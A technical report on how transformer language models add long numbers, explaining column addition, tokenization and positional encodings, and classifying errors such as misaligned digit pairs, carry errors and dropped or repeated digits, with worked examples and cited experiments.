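# Digit-misalignment errors and carry errors in transformer addition of long numbers

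## Column addition and what a transformer must do to perform it

Column addition is the schoolbook method for adding whole numbers. One lines up the numbers by place value, adds each column starting from the right, and carries a 1 to the next column whenever a column reaches ten. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, can learn to add from worked examples alone. Small transformers can be nearly perfect on numbers as long as those in their training data, but they often fail on longer ones. The network may add digits from different columns, drop or repeat a digit, or pair the digits correctly but get a carry wrong. Distinguishing these errors requires an exact statement of the correct procedure and some idea of how a transformer reads and writes numbers.

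### The formula and a worked sum

The numbers to add are the operands. A column consists of the operand digits that share a place value, such as the hundreds. The raw column sum is the sum of those digits alone, and the full column sum is the raw sum plus the carry coming in from the column to the right. Two rules then fix the whole answer:

output digit = (raw column sum + incoming carry) mod 10

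outgoing carry = 1 if the full column sum is 10 or more, otherwise 0

Here "mod 10" means the remainder after division by 10, which is the last digit of the full sum. The units column has no incoming carry. With two operands, a full sum is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is at most 1. If the leftmost column produces a carry, that 1 becomes an extra digit at the front of the answer. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) gives the same rule for any number of operands, where carries can be larger (up to 3 with four operands).

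The sum 347265 + 182536 = 529801 serves as the example from here on. In the order in which a person would work:

| Column | Digits | Raw column sum | Incoming carry | Full column sum | Output digit | Outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5, 6 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Tens | 6, 3 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 2, 5 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Thousands | 7, 2 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
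| Ten-thousands | 4, 8 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundred-thousands | 3, 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

From left to right, the raw sums are 4, 12, 9, 7, 9, 11 and the full sums are 5, 12, 9, 8, 10, 11. The last digits of the full sums form the answer, 529801.

Two columns have a raw sum of 9. The tens column receives a carry, reaches 10 and sends a carry on, while the thousands column receives none and stays at 9. Only at a raw sum of 9 does the outgoing carry depend on the incoming one, because a column at 8 or below never sends a carry and a column at 10 or above always does. Changing one digit of an operand can therefore change several digits of the answer. If the final 6 of the second operand is replaced with a 4, the answer becomes 529799, with three digits different, because the units no longer send a carry through the tens into the hundreds.

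### Tokens, attention and position

A language model receives a number as a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. In the simplest arrangement, each digit is one token, and "347265+182536=" is 14 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately.

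*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, defines attention as a weighted sum. Each token yields three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network takes the dot product of its query with the keys of the other tokens, scales the results, and uses the softmax function to convert them into positive weights that add up to 1. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, attention in effect fetches the content of a single token. Language models also mask out later tokens, so information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. To write the tens digit of the example, a transformer could use one attention head (one of several such operations that run in parallel) to fetch the 6 from the first operand and another to fetch the 3 from the second, then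 add them in the feed-forward network.

The dot product, however, contains no information about a token's position. *Position Encoding in Transformers*, a survey (Li, 2026), shows algebraically that without a mask or a position signal, shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way. For such a network, 347265 and 562743 would be the same collection of digits. Transformers therefore usually include a positional encoding, which marks each token's position. There are two broad types of positional encoding.

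An absolute encoding gives every position its own vector. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version, in which consecutive tokens get consecutive whole numbers and each number has a learned vector that the network adds to the token's own vector. In the example, the leading 3 has number 1, the plus sign 7 and the equals sign 14. A relative encoding represents the distance between the fetching token and the token it fetches from. Rotary encoding, the best-known kind, rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, so the positional part of their dot product depends only on the difference between the two positions. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard for large language models.

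The choice of position encoding matters for length generalization, which means correct performance on inputs longer than any in training. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, give the example of training on 10-digit addition and testing on 20-digit addition. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, studied a minimal version of the problem. They trained a single attention head to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one, using sequences of 8 to 16 tokens, and tested it on sequences of up to 48. When the target was one place back, the head with rotary encoding was right 83 percent of the time at length 48. The head with learned absolute positions was perfect within the training range but fell to about 7 percent outside it, where guessing would score 5 percent, because training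 never adjusted the vectors for positions beyond the sixteenth.

Relative encoding does not solve addition, because the distance between an answer digit and the matching operand digits changes with the length of the operands, whereas the distance in the copying task is fixed. Suppose both operands and the answer have n digits, written from the left with one token per digit. The token from which the network predicts an answer digit is then 2n + 1 places after the matching digit of the first operand and n places after the matching digit of the second. These distances are 13 and 6 for the six-digit example and 15 and 7 for a seven-digit sum, so a head that has learned to attend 13 places back will pick out the wrong digit in the longer sum. The distances also increase by one whenever a final carry makes the answer longer, which is one reason researchers often pad with zeros. Cho and colleagues,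 for example, rewrite 653 + 49 = 702 as 653 + 049 = 0702 so that the layout depends only on the length of the longer operand.

A network could in principle find the right operand digit by counting from the plus sign or by using marks placed beside the digits, rather than by distance. Below, "lookup" means finding that digit in the input, whether by its position or by content that marks it.

Many commercial models use longer tokens, which complicates column addition. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models and the early Llama models split numbers into single digits, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. With three-digit tokens, the example becomes 347|265 + 182|536 = 529|801, a sum with two columns in base 1000. These numbers divide evenly because six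 is a multiple of three, but other lengths leave a shorter token. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut numbers into threes from the left. That turns 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 into 830|208|0 + 352|945|6 = 118|315|36, where the first answer token starts one place value higher than the first token of either operand. Llama 3.1 cuts numbers the same way, so, as *IGC* (2025) points out, one cannot tell which token holds the hundreds without knowing how long the whole number is.

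### Which digit comes first

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, emits one, appends it to the input and runs again. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and cannot loop within a single run, but, as Zhou and colleagues observe, the repeated runs act as a loop. Column addition is a loop over columns, so whether each run can handle one column depends on the order in which the model writes the digits.

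In standard order, the network writes digits from left to right, but carries move from right to left. The first digit here is 5, although its own column adds up only to 4, so the network must already have established that the ten-thousands column sends a carry. That is easy because the column's raw sum is 12. The next digit is harder, since it is 2 or 3 depending on whether the thousands column carries. The thousands add up to 9, so they carry only if the hundreds do, and the hundreds add up to 7, which is too low to carry even with a carry from the tens. The digit is therefore 2. In the worst case, the first digit of the answer depends on the last digits of the numbers being added, as when 347265 + 152735 gives 500000 but 347265 + 152734 gives 499999.

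Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) state this as a lemma in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*. It says that an algorithm that writes the digits from the highest down must have access to all digits of both operands from the first step. Their second lemma covers reversed order, in which the model writes the units first, so the example's answer becomes 108925. Each step then requires only the two digits of one column and the carry from the column before. The output does not include that carry, but it is easy to recover. In the example, the tens digits 6 and 3 add up to 9, but the model wrote 0, so a carry must have come in from the units and another must have gone out to the hundreds.

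Lee and colleagues trained a network of about 10.6 million parameters on sums of up to three digits. In standard order, its accuracy levelled off a little above 85 percent even with 10,000 training examples, but in reversed order it jumped to near-perfect at around 2,500 examples.

Transformers can learn to add in standard order, and *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how they do it. In its experiments, small transformers learned three-digit addition in both orders. Simple classifiers, known as probes, were then trained to read later answer digits from the network's internal vectors just before it wrote the first. With one-digit tokens throughout, the probe for the second answer digit was right 11 percent of the time in reversed order, about chance, and 29 percent in standard order. With three-digit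 input tokens and one-digit output tokens, it was right 12 percent of the time in reversed order and 69 percent in standard order. Training rewards only the digit due at each step, so the networks learned to compute ahead because the first digit requires it. The probes' frequent failures are weaker evidence against this than they seem, since writing the first digit takes only the carry out of the next column and not that column's digit.

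When each output token holds three digits, the network must determine all three in one forward pass, and a random guess among the valid tokens is right once in a thousand times instead of once in ten.

### Two subtasks

For each output digit, a transformer has to do two things: find the right pair of operand digits, and sum them with the incoming carry. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, describe the task in nearly these words. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, instead separates adding the digits of a column from carrying the one, and found that in small two-layer networks the first layer mostly added the digits while the second handled the carry. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a co-author of the study by Lee and colleagues, names three requirements: aligning the digits, adding each pair, and passing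 the carry along. The two-way division keeps his first requirement and merges the other two, which is useful because finding the digits and summing them respond so differently to length.

Summing has finitely many cases. There are ten possibilities for each digit and two for the carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200. Short sums are enough to teach them all. Take every sum of two numbers from 00 to 99, which is 10,000 sums. Each pair of tens digits occurs in 100 of them, 45 times with a carry from the units and 55 times without, so the full set of two-digit sums already contains all 200 cases, a point that Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, makes the basis of a series of experiments. A hundred-digit sum adds nothing new to this list. (Three-digit tokens raise the count to 1000 × 1000 × 2, or two million. The list is still finite, but a training set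 could easily leave gaps in it.)

No such list covers finding the digits to add. Each extra digit in the numbers introduces positions that were not in the network's training data, and distances between digits that are either new or belong to a different column than before. A transformer can have all 200 cases right and still fail on the first seven-digit sum it receives, because it selects the wrong two digits, even though it adds them correctly.

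A transformer can add 10-digit numbers with very few parameters, so capacity is not the obstacle. Papailiopoulos runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers. The smallest entry with weights set by hand has 10 parameters, the smallest trained one has 62, and both got every test sum right. But the contest tests no number longer than 10 digits, so an entry can win with a lookup rule that works only at that length.

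The division is clearest in reversed order, because the carry is available when the network reaches each column. In standard order, the network must work out the carry from columns it has not yet written, so it must also find the digits in those columns. The count of 200 takes the incoming carry as given and leaves out the work of obtaining it. That work can grow with the length of the numbers, because a longer sum can contain a longer run of nines between a carry and the digit that depends on it.

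Suppose a transformer outputs 529701 for the example, with a 7 in the hundreds place where an 8 belongs. It may have retrieved the right digits but failed to carry from the tens. Or it may have retrieved a wrong digit when computing whether the tens would carry, then done the arithmetic correctly. Both errors produce the same output, so when a longer sum goes wrong, the answer alone may not show which subtask failed.

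## Misalignment errors: adding the wrong pair of digits

A network makes a misalignment error when it computes an output digit from operand digits that do not belong to the same column. To state this exactly, number the columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units, and let a(i) and b(i) be the digits of the first and second operand in column i. Where the correct rule adds a(i) and b(i), a network whose lookup fails at column i computes:

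output digit = (a(i + s) + b(i + t) + incoming carry) mod 10

The offsets s and t are whole numbers, not both zero. An offset of 1 means the network took the digit one place too far to the left, and −1 means one place too far to the right.

The formula also covers the case s = t, where the network pairs the right digits but writes their sum in the wrong place. If both offsets are −1 in every column, the example comes out as 5298010, the correct sum with a zero on the end. If both are 1, the answer loses its units digit and becomes 52980, or 52979 if the network also ignores the carry from the column it skipped. Because the answer is displaced, this case belongs with the position errors (dropped, repeated and cut-off digits), and only cases where s and t differ are misalignment errors.

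### Whole-operand shifts and neighbour reads

In a whole-operand shift, every digit of one operand is misplaced by the same number of columns. Shifting the first operand of the example one place to the left gives 3472650 + 182536 = 3655186, and shifting the second instead gives 347265 + 1825360 = 2172625. Neither result matches the correct sum, 529801, in any place.

Shifting one operand right pairs the same digits as shifting the other left. Moving the second operand one place right, so that its last digit is dropped, gives 347265 + 18253 = 365518, which is 3655186 without the final 6. Which digits are paired depends only on the difference between s and t. A shifted sum can therefore have the normal number of digits, but its leading digits still reveal the error. Shifts arise most naturally when the operands differ in length. The sum 347265 + 1825 is 349090, but a network that aligns the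 numbers on the left adds 182500 and gets 529765.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) uses "misalignment" only for errors in which the operands are shifted, and tests for them by comparing a model's answer with the sums that shifted operands would give. This excludes neighbour reads, in which the network uses the digit next to the correct one in just one or a few columns. Neighbour reads occur in the 11-digit sums of small models working beyond their training length.

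In the thousands column of the example, the digits are 7 and 2. If the network reads the 5 from the second operand's hundreds column instead of the 2, it computes 7 + 5 = 12 and writes 2 instead of 9. The ten-thousands digit depends on how the network computes the carry. If it also uses the misread 5 for the carry, the ten-thousands column becomes 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 and the answer is 532801, which is the correct sum of 347265 and 185536. If another part of the network computes the carry from the correct digits, the thousands column produces no carry and the answer is 522801, with one wrong digit.

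| Error | Offsets | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | s = t = 0 | 529801 |
| First operand one place left | s = −1 in every column, t = 0 | 3655186 |
| Second operand one place left | s = 0, t = −1 in every column | 2172625 |
| Neighbour read, misread digit sets the carry | t = −1 in the thousands only | 532801 |
| Neighbour read, carry computed separately | t = −1 in the thousands only | 522801 |
| Displaced answer (not a misalignment) | s = t = −1 in every column | 5298010 |

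The separate carry is a realistic possibility. In the small model that *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) analyzes, different attention heads handle the plain digit sum and the use of a carry, and carry use lagged behind the digit sum during training. Heads can also divide the work by operand. *From Interpolation to Extrapolation* (2023) describes an addition network in which one head in the last layer attended to the first operand. If each operand has its own head, one head can attend to the wrong digit while the other attends to the right one, as an error with s = 0 and t ≠ 0 requires.

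The wrong digit might be a neighbour because the network also uses the adjacent column to work out the carry, so it probably gives that column some attention even when it adds correctly. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) includes an attention map from a network trained to add numbers of up to four digits in reversed order. The network attended mainly to the relevant operand digits and somewhat less to the digits preceding them. A small change in the attention weights could give the neighbouring digit the most attention, though the map does not establish that errors arise this way.

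Either neighbour-read answer could be mistaken for the result of a different error. A network would also write 522801 if it displaced a single column of the answer, adding 4 and 8 where it should have added 7 and 2. In 532801, the first wrong digit from the left is a 3 that should be a 2, as if the thousands column, whose full sum is 9, had wrongly sent a carry. The next digit rules out an invented carry as the only error, since that would have left the 9 unchanged and given 539801.

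### What a random misread looks like

The following rates show how often a misread would look like a carry error or like no error. They were calculated for this report, not taken from the literature.

If the network reads one wrong digit, the output digit changes by the difference between the misread digit and the correct one, mod 10. Each of the ten possible differences is equally likely if the misread digit is independent of the correct one and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. In sums of random numbers, a neighbouring digit meets these conditions unless it is the leading digit, which is never 0.

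When a model reads a digit from the wrong position, that digit differs from the correct one by 0 to 9, mod 10. If the digits are random, these ten differences are equally likely, so one misread in ten changes nothing. Of the nine differences that change the output digit, two (1 and 9, which is the same as −1) leave it off by exactly one, mod 10, which is about 22 percent of visible errors. In a sum of two numbers, a missed or invented carry always changes a digit by exactly one, mod 10, so a single off-by-one digit could come from either cause, but a batch of errors mostly larger than one cannot come from carries alone.

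The 2-in-9 rate describes only the misread column. If the misread digit also sets the outgoing carry, it can make the column to the left wrong too, always by one. If the misread digit differs from the correct one by d, counting 0 and 9 as nine apart, the carry flips for d of the ten possible digits in the other operand. Averaged over all cases, 33 in 100 misreads flip the carry. Among visible misreads, the rate is 11 in 30. If a grader reads answers from the left and checks only the first wrong digit, about 55 percent of visible misreads will look off by one, rather than 22 percent. Grading this way can misclassify many neighbour reads as carry errors.

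When a whole operand is shifted, the same reasoning applies to every column, so each digit of the sum has about a one in ten chance of matching the correct digit in that position.

Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers and found that, when the answer was longer than both operands, it got only 8.25 percent right. Nearly all the wrong answers had the first three digits correct and the fourth wrong. The sizes of the errors in the fourth digit were spread fairly evenly, with a slight excess of errors of one. That looks much more like a near-random digit than a faulty carry. The slight excess is not evidence of faulty carries, because 20 percent of random misreads that change the digit change it by one, and only 2 percent change it by nine. But the even spread does not prove a misread, because it would also appear if the model had found the right digits and guessed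 their sum.

### Why lookup by position breaks at unseen lengths

Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, use the addition of two three-digit numbers to explain the problem. The easiest rule for a network to learn from such examples is to pair digits at fixed positions, such as tokens 1 and 5. When the numbers have four digits, the second one starts at token 6, and token 4 holds a digit instead of the plus sign. Training on three-digit numbers doesn't teach the network how to handle a digit in that position.

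In a five-digit sum, each digit of the first operand stands six tokens before its partner. A model that always pairs digits six tokens apart will align five-digit sums correctly but misalign the running example, 347265+182536. It pairs the leading 3 with the plus sign, the 4 with the 1, the 7 with the 8, and so on, until it pairs the final 5 with the 3 from the tens column. This shifts the whole second operand one place to the right, so the model adds 18253 instead of 182536 and gets 365518.

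Real networks seldom misalign digits this consistently, because training on several lengths at once rules out a single fixed pairing, and the new positions cause other problems. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on sums of up to five digits, and all were perfect within that range. With absolute positions, the best network got 3.1 percent of six-digit sums right and none of the longer ones they tested, while the best network with relative positions got 99.9 percent right at ten digits. Jelassi and colleagues argue that a network with absolute positions has to learn the rules of addition separately for every position.

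They also tested the rival explanation that relative positions might help with carrying rather than lookup, since they tell each token about its neighbours. They removed the carries from addition, so that 99 and 35 make 24. Networks with absolute positions still failed on longer inputs and networks with relative positions still succeeded, so carrying cannot explain the failures on this task.

One result from Jelassi and colleagues is hard to explain if the errors come only from looking up the wrong digits. When the task was to give only the last two digits of the sum, a network with absolute positions was right 73.3 percent of the time on ten-digit operands, a length it had never trained on, so it must often have found the right digits. They conclude that the changing length of the answer is a large part of the difficulty.

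With relative positions, carries can be a bigger obstacle than misalignment. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) reports the same kind of carry-free test, in a layout where each digit's partner is a fixed distance away. A network with relative positions learned that task easily, which the paper presents as evidence that carries are the main obstacle in addition. The two results are compatible because a fixed distance removes most of the difficulty of finding the right digit, leaving the difficulty of carrying.

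In the ordinary layout, the distance is not fixed. In standard order it grows with the length of the operands, as the previous section showed. In reversed order it also grows by two tokens at every step, because the network writes the answer from the units up while the operands run from the highest digit down. In the six-digit example, the distances back to the matching digits of the second operand are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and those to the first are 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. A seventh digit adds a distance of 13 for the second operand and changes all the distances for the first, which become 9, 11 and so on up to 21.

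Transformers can do worse at distances they weren't trained on, even when all the positions are familiar. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, kept the input at 256 tokens and trained eight-layer networks to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25. Every network did well at those delays and worse at others. Networks with rotary encoding did worst, and those with no explicit positional encoding did best. Training on a wider range of delays extended the range over which the networks did well, but with diminishing returns.

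Lookup can fail abruptly, and this is clearest in a task with almost no arithmetic. In *Your Context Is Not an Array*, Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic (2024) trained language models to track whether the number of 1s so far in a string of bits is odd or even. Each step needs the current bit and the previous output. They trained on strings of 10 to 20 bits, then gave a model a 40-bit string and measured how much each input token influenced each output. Up to the 20th output, the influence came from the correct bit, but immediately afterwards the pattern was scrambled. They attribute this to transformers finding tokens well by content but badly by index. Consistent with that, placing matching marker tokens beside the bits restored the lookup.

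### Copying from three places back

The cleanest measurement of positional lookup comes from Singh and colleagues, whose single-head copying task appeared in the previous section. To check that the result did not depend on such a tiny network, they built a transformer with two layers, four heads per layer and the usual feed-forward parts. Its task was a fixed shift. At every position i, the network had to output the token that stood three places earlier:

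out[i] = in[i − 3]

Models trained on sequences of at most 16 tokens were tested on sequences of up to 48. At length 48, accuracy was 1.00 with rotary encoding and 0.37 with learned absolute positions.

The network still worked at the first 16 positions, which it had trained on, but its outputs at later positions were no better than guesses. Its accuracy was 0.66 at length 24, 0.51 at length 32 and 0.37 at length 48, close to the share of each sequence that the first 16 positions make up (0.67, 0.50 and 0.33). Accuracy fell with length because untrained positions make up more of a longer sequence.

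The attention weights fit this account. Singh and colleagues identified the head that did the shifting and plotted its attention by distance. With rotary encoding, the curves for lengths 16 and 48 coincided and peaked three places back. With absolute positions, the curve had the same peak at length 16, but at length 48 the attention spread over many positions. As in the single-head network, this happens because training never adjusts the vectors for later positions. They stay at their random starting values or, if the training method shrinks unused weights, move towards zero. Attempts to fix the single-head network after training, by stretching the trained positions over the longer input or reusing the last one, left its accuracy at chance.

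Rotary encoding also has a weakness, though a milder one, because every extra token takes a share of the attention. In a single-head network copying from two places back, the highest attention weight fell from 0.83 at length 12 to 0.69 at length 48. With the same width split over four heads, it fell from 0.67 to 0.30. The correct token still gets the most attention, but as the sequence grows, more of what the head copies comes from other tokens.

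Not every relative encoding lets a head attend at a chosen distance. ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty from the attention score in proportion to distance, reached about 0.97 accuracy when the target was the token immediately before. When the target was two places back, accuracy fell to between 0.11 and 0.13 because the head attended one place back instead. The form of the encoding is enough to cause this systematic error.

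### What a single head can carry over to longer inputs

Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, ask which lookups a single attention head can still perform when the input length changes. The head's attention scores depend only on positions, not on tokens. Each position has one earlier position as its target, and the head succeeds if the target gets the highest score.

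Their alignment score, written α(L), predicts the outcome without training a transformer. First they fit the head's positional scores to the task at a short length, 20 in most of their experiments. Then they apply the same scoring rule, unchanged, to a longer sequence of length L, and count:

α(L) = new positions where the target has the strictly highest score ÷ all new positions that the task tests

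With rotary encoding, the score is 1 for finding the previous token. It is 0 for copying the first half of a sequence into the second half, because the distance to the target is half the sequence's length and so grows with the sequence.

Theorem 1 shows that a head that solves the task at the short length also solves it at length L if its score α(L) is 1, with a clear margin in both cases. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so lengthening the input doesn't change what the head does at the old positions. A score of 1 means that the head is also correct at the new ones.

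Theorem 2 covers relative encodings. If a head's score, as a function of distance, has one highest peak at distance c, the head attends exactly c places back wherever at least c tokens come before, regardless of sequence length. So α(L) approaches 1 if and only if the task requires the same distance at all but a vanishing share of the new positions and the encoding can put its peak at that distance while still solving the task at the short length. Fixed shifts meet both conditions under rotary encoding. Copying or reversing a half-sequence does not meet them. ALiBi fails even for the previous token because its score can only fall with distance, which agrees with the misses that Singh and colleagues saw at two places back.

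Absolute positions have the opposite limitation from relative ones. If every new position reuses the last trained vector, a head can still find a fixed position, such as the second token of the input, but not a token at a fixed distance. Neither type lets a head find a token whose distance keeps growing.

Han and colleagues checked the theory against 2,625 measurements on small trained transformers, with five encodings and seven tasks. In networks with one layer and one head, the score completely separated the 6 combinations of encoding and task that generalized from the 29 that did not. Larger networks sometimes succeeded despite a low score. With two layers and four heads, ALiBi networks found the previous token at length 60 every time, up from 18 percent with a single head, although the score was still 0. A low score therefore does not rule out success in a network that has several heads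 or can use the content of the tokens. A high score is a good sign at every size but does not guarantee success. For rotary encoding on the task of finding the first token, the score at length 30 was 0.80, but the trained networks were correct only 13 percent of the time.

Theorem 2 does not carry over directly to addition. In standard order, the distance to each operand grows with length, as in the copying task. In reversed order, the distances to the second operand are those of the reversal task. A single peak cannot fit them, because the head must score a distance of 1 above a distance of 3 to write the units, but 3 above 1 to write the tens. A single head that used only relative position therefore could not fetch these digits even at the training length.

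But networks do learn reversed addition, so they must be doing something else. They have several heads and layers, and they can use the plus sign or their own earlier output as a landmark. Han and colleagues state that addition falls outside Theorem 2 because its targets depend on the content of the tokens, and they note that two heads together can copy a half-sequence. Singh and colleagues leave arithmetic to later work, and neither group trained a network on addition.

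Their results show that lookup by position can fail even when no arithmetic is involved. They do not establish that this failure causes transformers' errors on long sums, or predict which wrong digit a network would use when adding. A head that spreads its attention over many digits fetches a blend of them, which might produce something like the random misread above. A head whose attention peaks one place off would produce neighbour reads or a whole-operand shift. Finding out which of these occurs requires examining the wrong answers of networks that add.

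## Dropped, repeated and cut-off digits

A network that pairs digits by a sound rule can still lose its place in a number. It may drop a digit from an operand as it reads, or read one twice. It may add correctly but leave a digit out of the answer or write one twice, and it may stop too early or run on. All of these are position errors. In the example, 347265 + 182536 = 529801, they look like this:

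| Position error | What happens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Digit lost from an operand | 182536 is read as 18536 | 365801 |
| Digit read twice | 182536 is read as 1822536 | 2169801 |
| Digit missing from the answer | The 0 is left out | 52981 |
| Digit repeated in the answer | The 8 is written twice | 5298801 |
| Answer stops too early | Writing ends after four digits | 5298 |
| Answer runs on | The last digit keeps coming | 52980111 |

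The displaced answers in the previous section are also examples of these errors, since 52980 stops one digit early and 5298010 runs one digit too long. When a network writes the digits in reverse order, stopping early drops the highest digits instead of the lowest. A network that writes 1, 0, 8, 9 and then stops has answered 9801 instead of 529801.

### A lost digit shifts part of an operand

When the network loses the 2 from 182536, it computes 347265 + 18536 = 365801. The last three digits are right. From the thousands up, the rest of the second operand has slid one column to the right, so the network adds 7 and 8 instead of 7 and 2, then 4 and 1, and finally 3 and nothing. In the offset notation used earlier, a digit lost from column k of the second operand means:

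t = 0 in the columns below k, and t = 1 in column k and above

A digit read twice in column k pushes the higher digits the other way:

t = 0 up to and including column k, and t = −1 above it

If 182536 is read as 1822536, adding 347265 gives 2169801 instead of 529801. The last four digits are still right because the thousands column still holds a 2, and the extra 2 shifts only the 8 and the 1 to the left.

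The column where the answer changes from correct to shifted shows where the error occurred. Counting from the units, the first wrong digit is in the column of a dropped digit, or one column to the left of a repeated one. Everything to its right stays correct because carries only move left. Shifting a whole operand affects the units as well, so there is no such change partway through the answer. A shifted column sometimes produces the correct digit by chance, which makes the error seem to start further left, and if a 2 is dropped from a number containing 22, it is impossible to tell which one is missing.

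For a model that aligns numbers from the left, the pattern reverses. It would treat 18536 as 185360 and get 532625, with the 1 and the 8 in their proper columns and every later digit shifted. If it read 1822536, it would add 347265 to the first six digits, 182253, and get 529518, where the first three digits are right. The boundary between right and wrong digits is less clear in this direction because a carry from the shifted part can cross into the correct part. In 532625, the ten-thousands digit is 3 instead of 2, even though the network read the 4 and the 8 in that column correctly, because 7 + 5 produces a carry and 7 + 2 does not. Someone who looked only at that digit would conclude that the network had added a carry by mistake.

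### Why digit-by-digit scoring misleads

The answer 52981 lacks a single 0. Aligned at the right with the correct sum, it disagrees in five of six places:

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer | – | 5 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 1 |

If the answer and the correct sum are aligned at the left, they disagree in only two digits. The count of wrong digits depends on the alignment, and neither count describes the mistake. This matters in practice because Bie and colleagues, for instance, pad the shorter number with zeros on the left before they compare digits in their test for carry errors.

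Edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance) avoids this. It is the smallest number of single-digit insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. For 52981 it is 1, because inserting a 0 repairs the answer. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i digits of the answer and the first j digits of the correct sum. A program fills in a table with the rule

D(i, j) = min( D(i − 1, j) + 1, D(i, j − 1) + 1, D(i − 1, j − 1) + c )

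where c is 0 if digit i of the answer equals digit j of the sum and 1 otherwise. The edges of the table are D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a study of memorized text, describes an extreme case in which two sequences differ at every position but are only two edits apart. The strings 052980 and 529801 are such a pair: deleting the leading 0 and adding a final 1 turns one into the other.

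The kind of edit matters as much as the number of edits. The answer 529701, with a missed carry, is also at distance 1, but correcting it takes a substitution, while correcting 52981 takes an insertion. Across many errors, distance alone can still help separate carry errors from misalignments. Bie and colleagues plotted the distances for wrong answers to sums of 40 to 80 digits and found two clusters for most of the commercial models, with many carry errors at small distances and many misalignments at large ones.

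Edit distance does not help with a digit lost from an operand, because the loss can change several digits of the sum. The answer 365801 is three substitutions away from 529801, and a digit-by-digit comparison also counts three errors. A better check is to recompute the sum with each operand digit left out or repeated in turn, and see whether any result matches the answer. For this example, that gives 24 candidates.

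Researchers can also keep one mistake from affecting the score on later tokens by giving the network the correct preceding output at every step, as Nevermann and Gros did in their copying tests. This measures each lookup separately, but it hides dropped digits because the correct output returns the network to the right position after every token.

### Losing the place while copying

Copying a string requires only keeping one's place, so it tests for this failure without involving arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that networks trained to copy strings of up to 40 tokens, with no token repeated, could copy strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings contained only two kinds of token, the networks failed on longer strings. They attribute the difference to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed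 it. This works as long as each token occurs only once in the original string.

Numbers longer than ten digits must repeat a digit. Suppose a network copies 4727195 by finding the last digit it wrote in the original number and copying what follows. If it has written 47 and matches the second 7 instead of the first, it continues with 195 and produces 47195, which is two digits short. If it has written 4727 and matches the first 7 instead of the second, it writes 27 again and produces 472727195. Matching a longer stretch of digits makes these errors rarer but does not rule them out. A random 20-digit number contains 19 overlapping two-digit stretches, which form 171 pairs. Each pair is identical with probability 1 in 100, so the number has 1.7 matching pairs on average.

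Large commercial models have the same weakness. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings built from two symbols, designed to contain repeated stretches, and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three failed on a substantial fraction of inputs, and accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50 percent. In a further test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000 and then flipped symbols at random. The models copied the string exactly less often when more blocks survived intact, as expected if they match local content.

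Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Copying Under Repetition* that leading models copied random letters almost flawlessly but often made long runs of one letter too long or too short. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5, given 300 identical characters, wrote 79,984 in one case and 224 in another. The model also returned nothing 112 times, but never on random strings.

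Guo and colleagues then trained small networks to copy up to 2,000 letters. The share of strings copied exactly, just below that limit, was:

| Positional encoding | Random letters | Runs of about 100 letters | One letter throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Rotary | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| ALiBi | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Hard-ALiBi | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Rotation of values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

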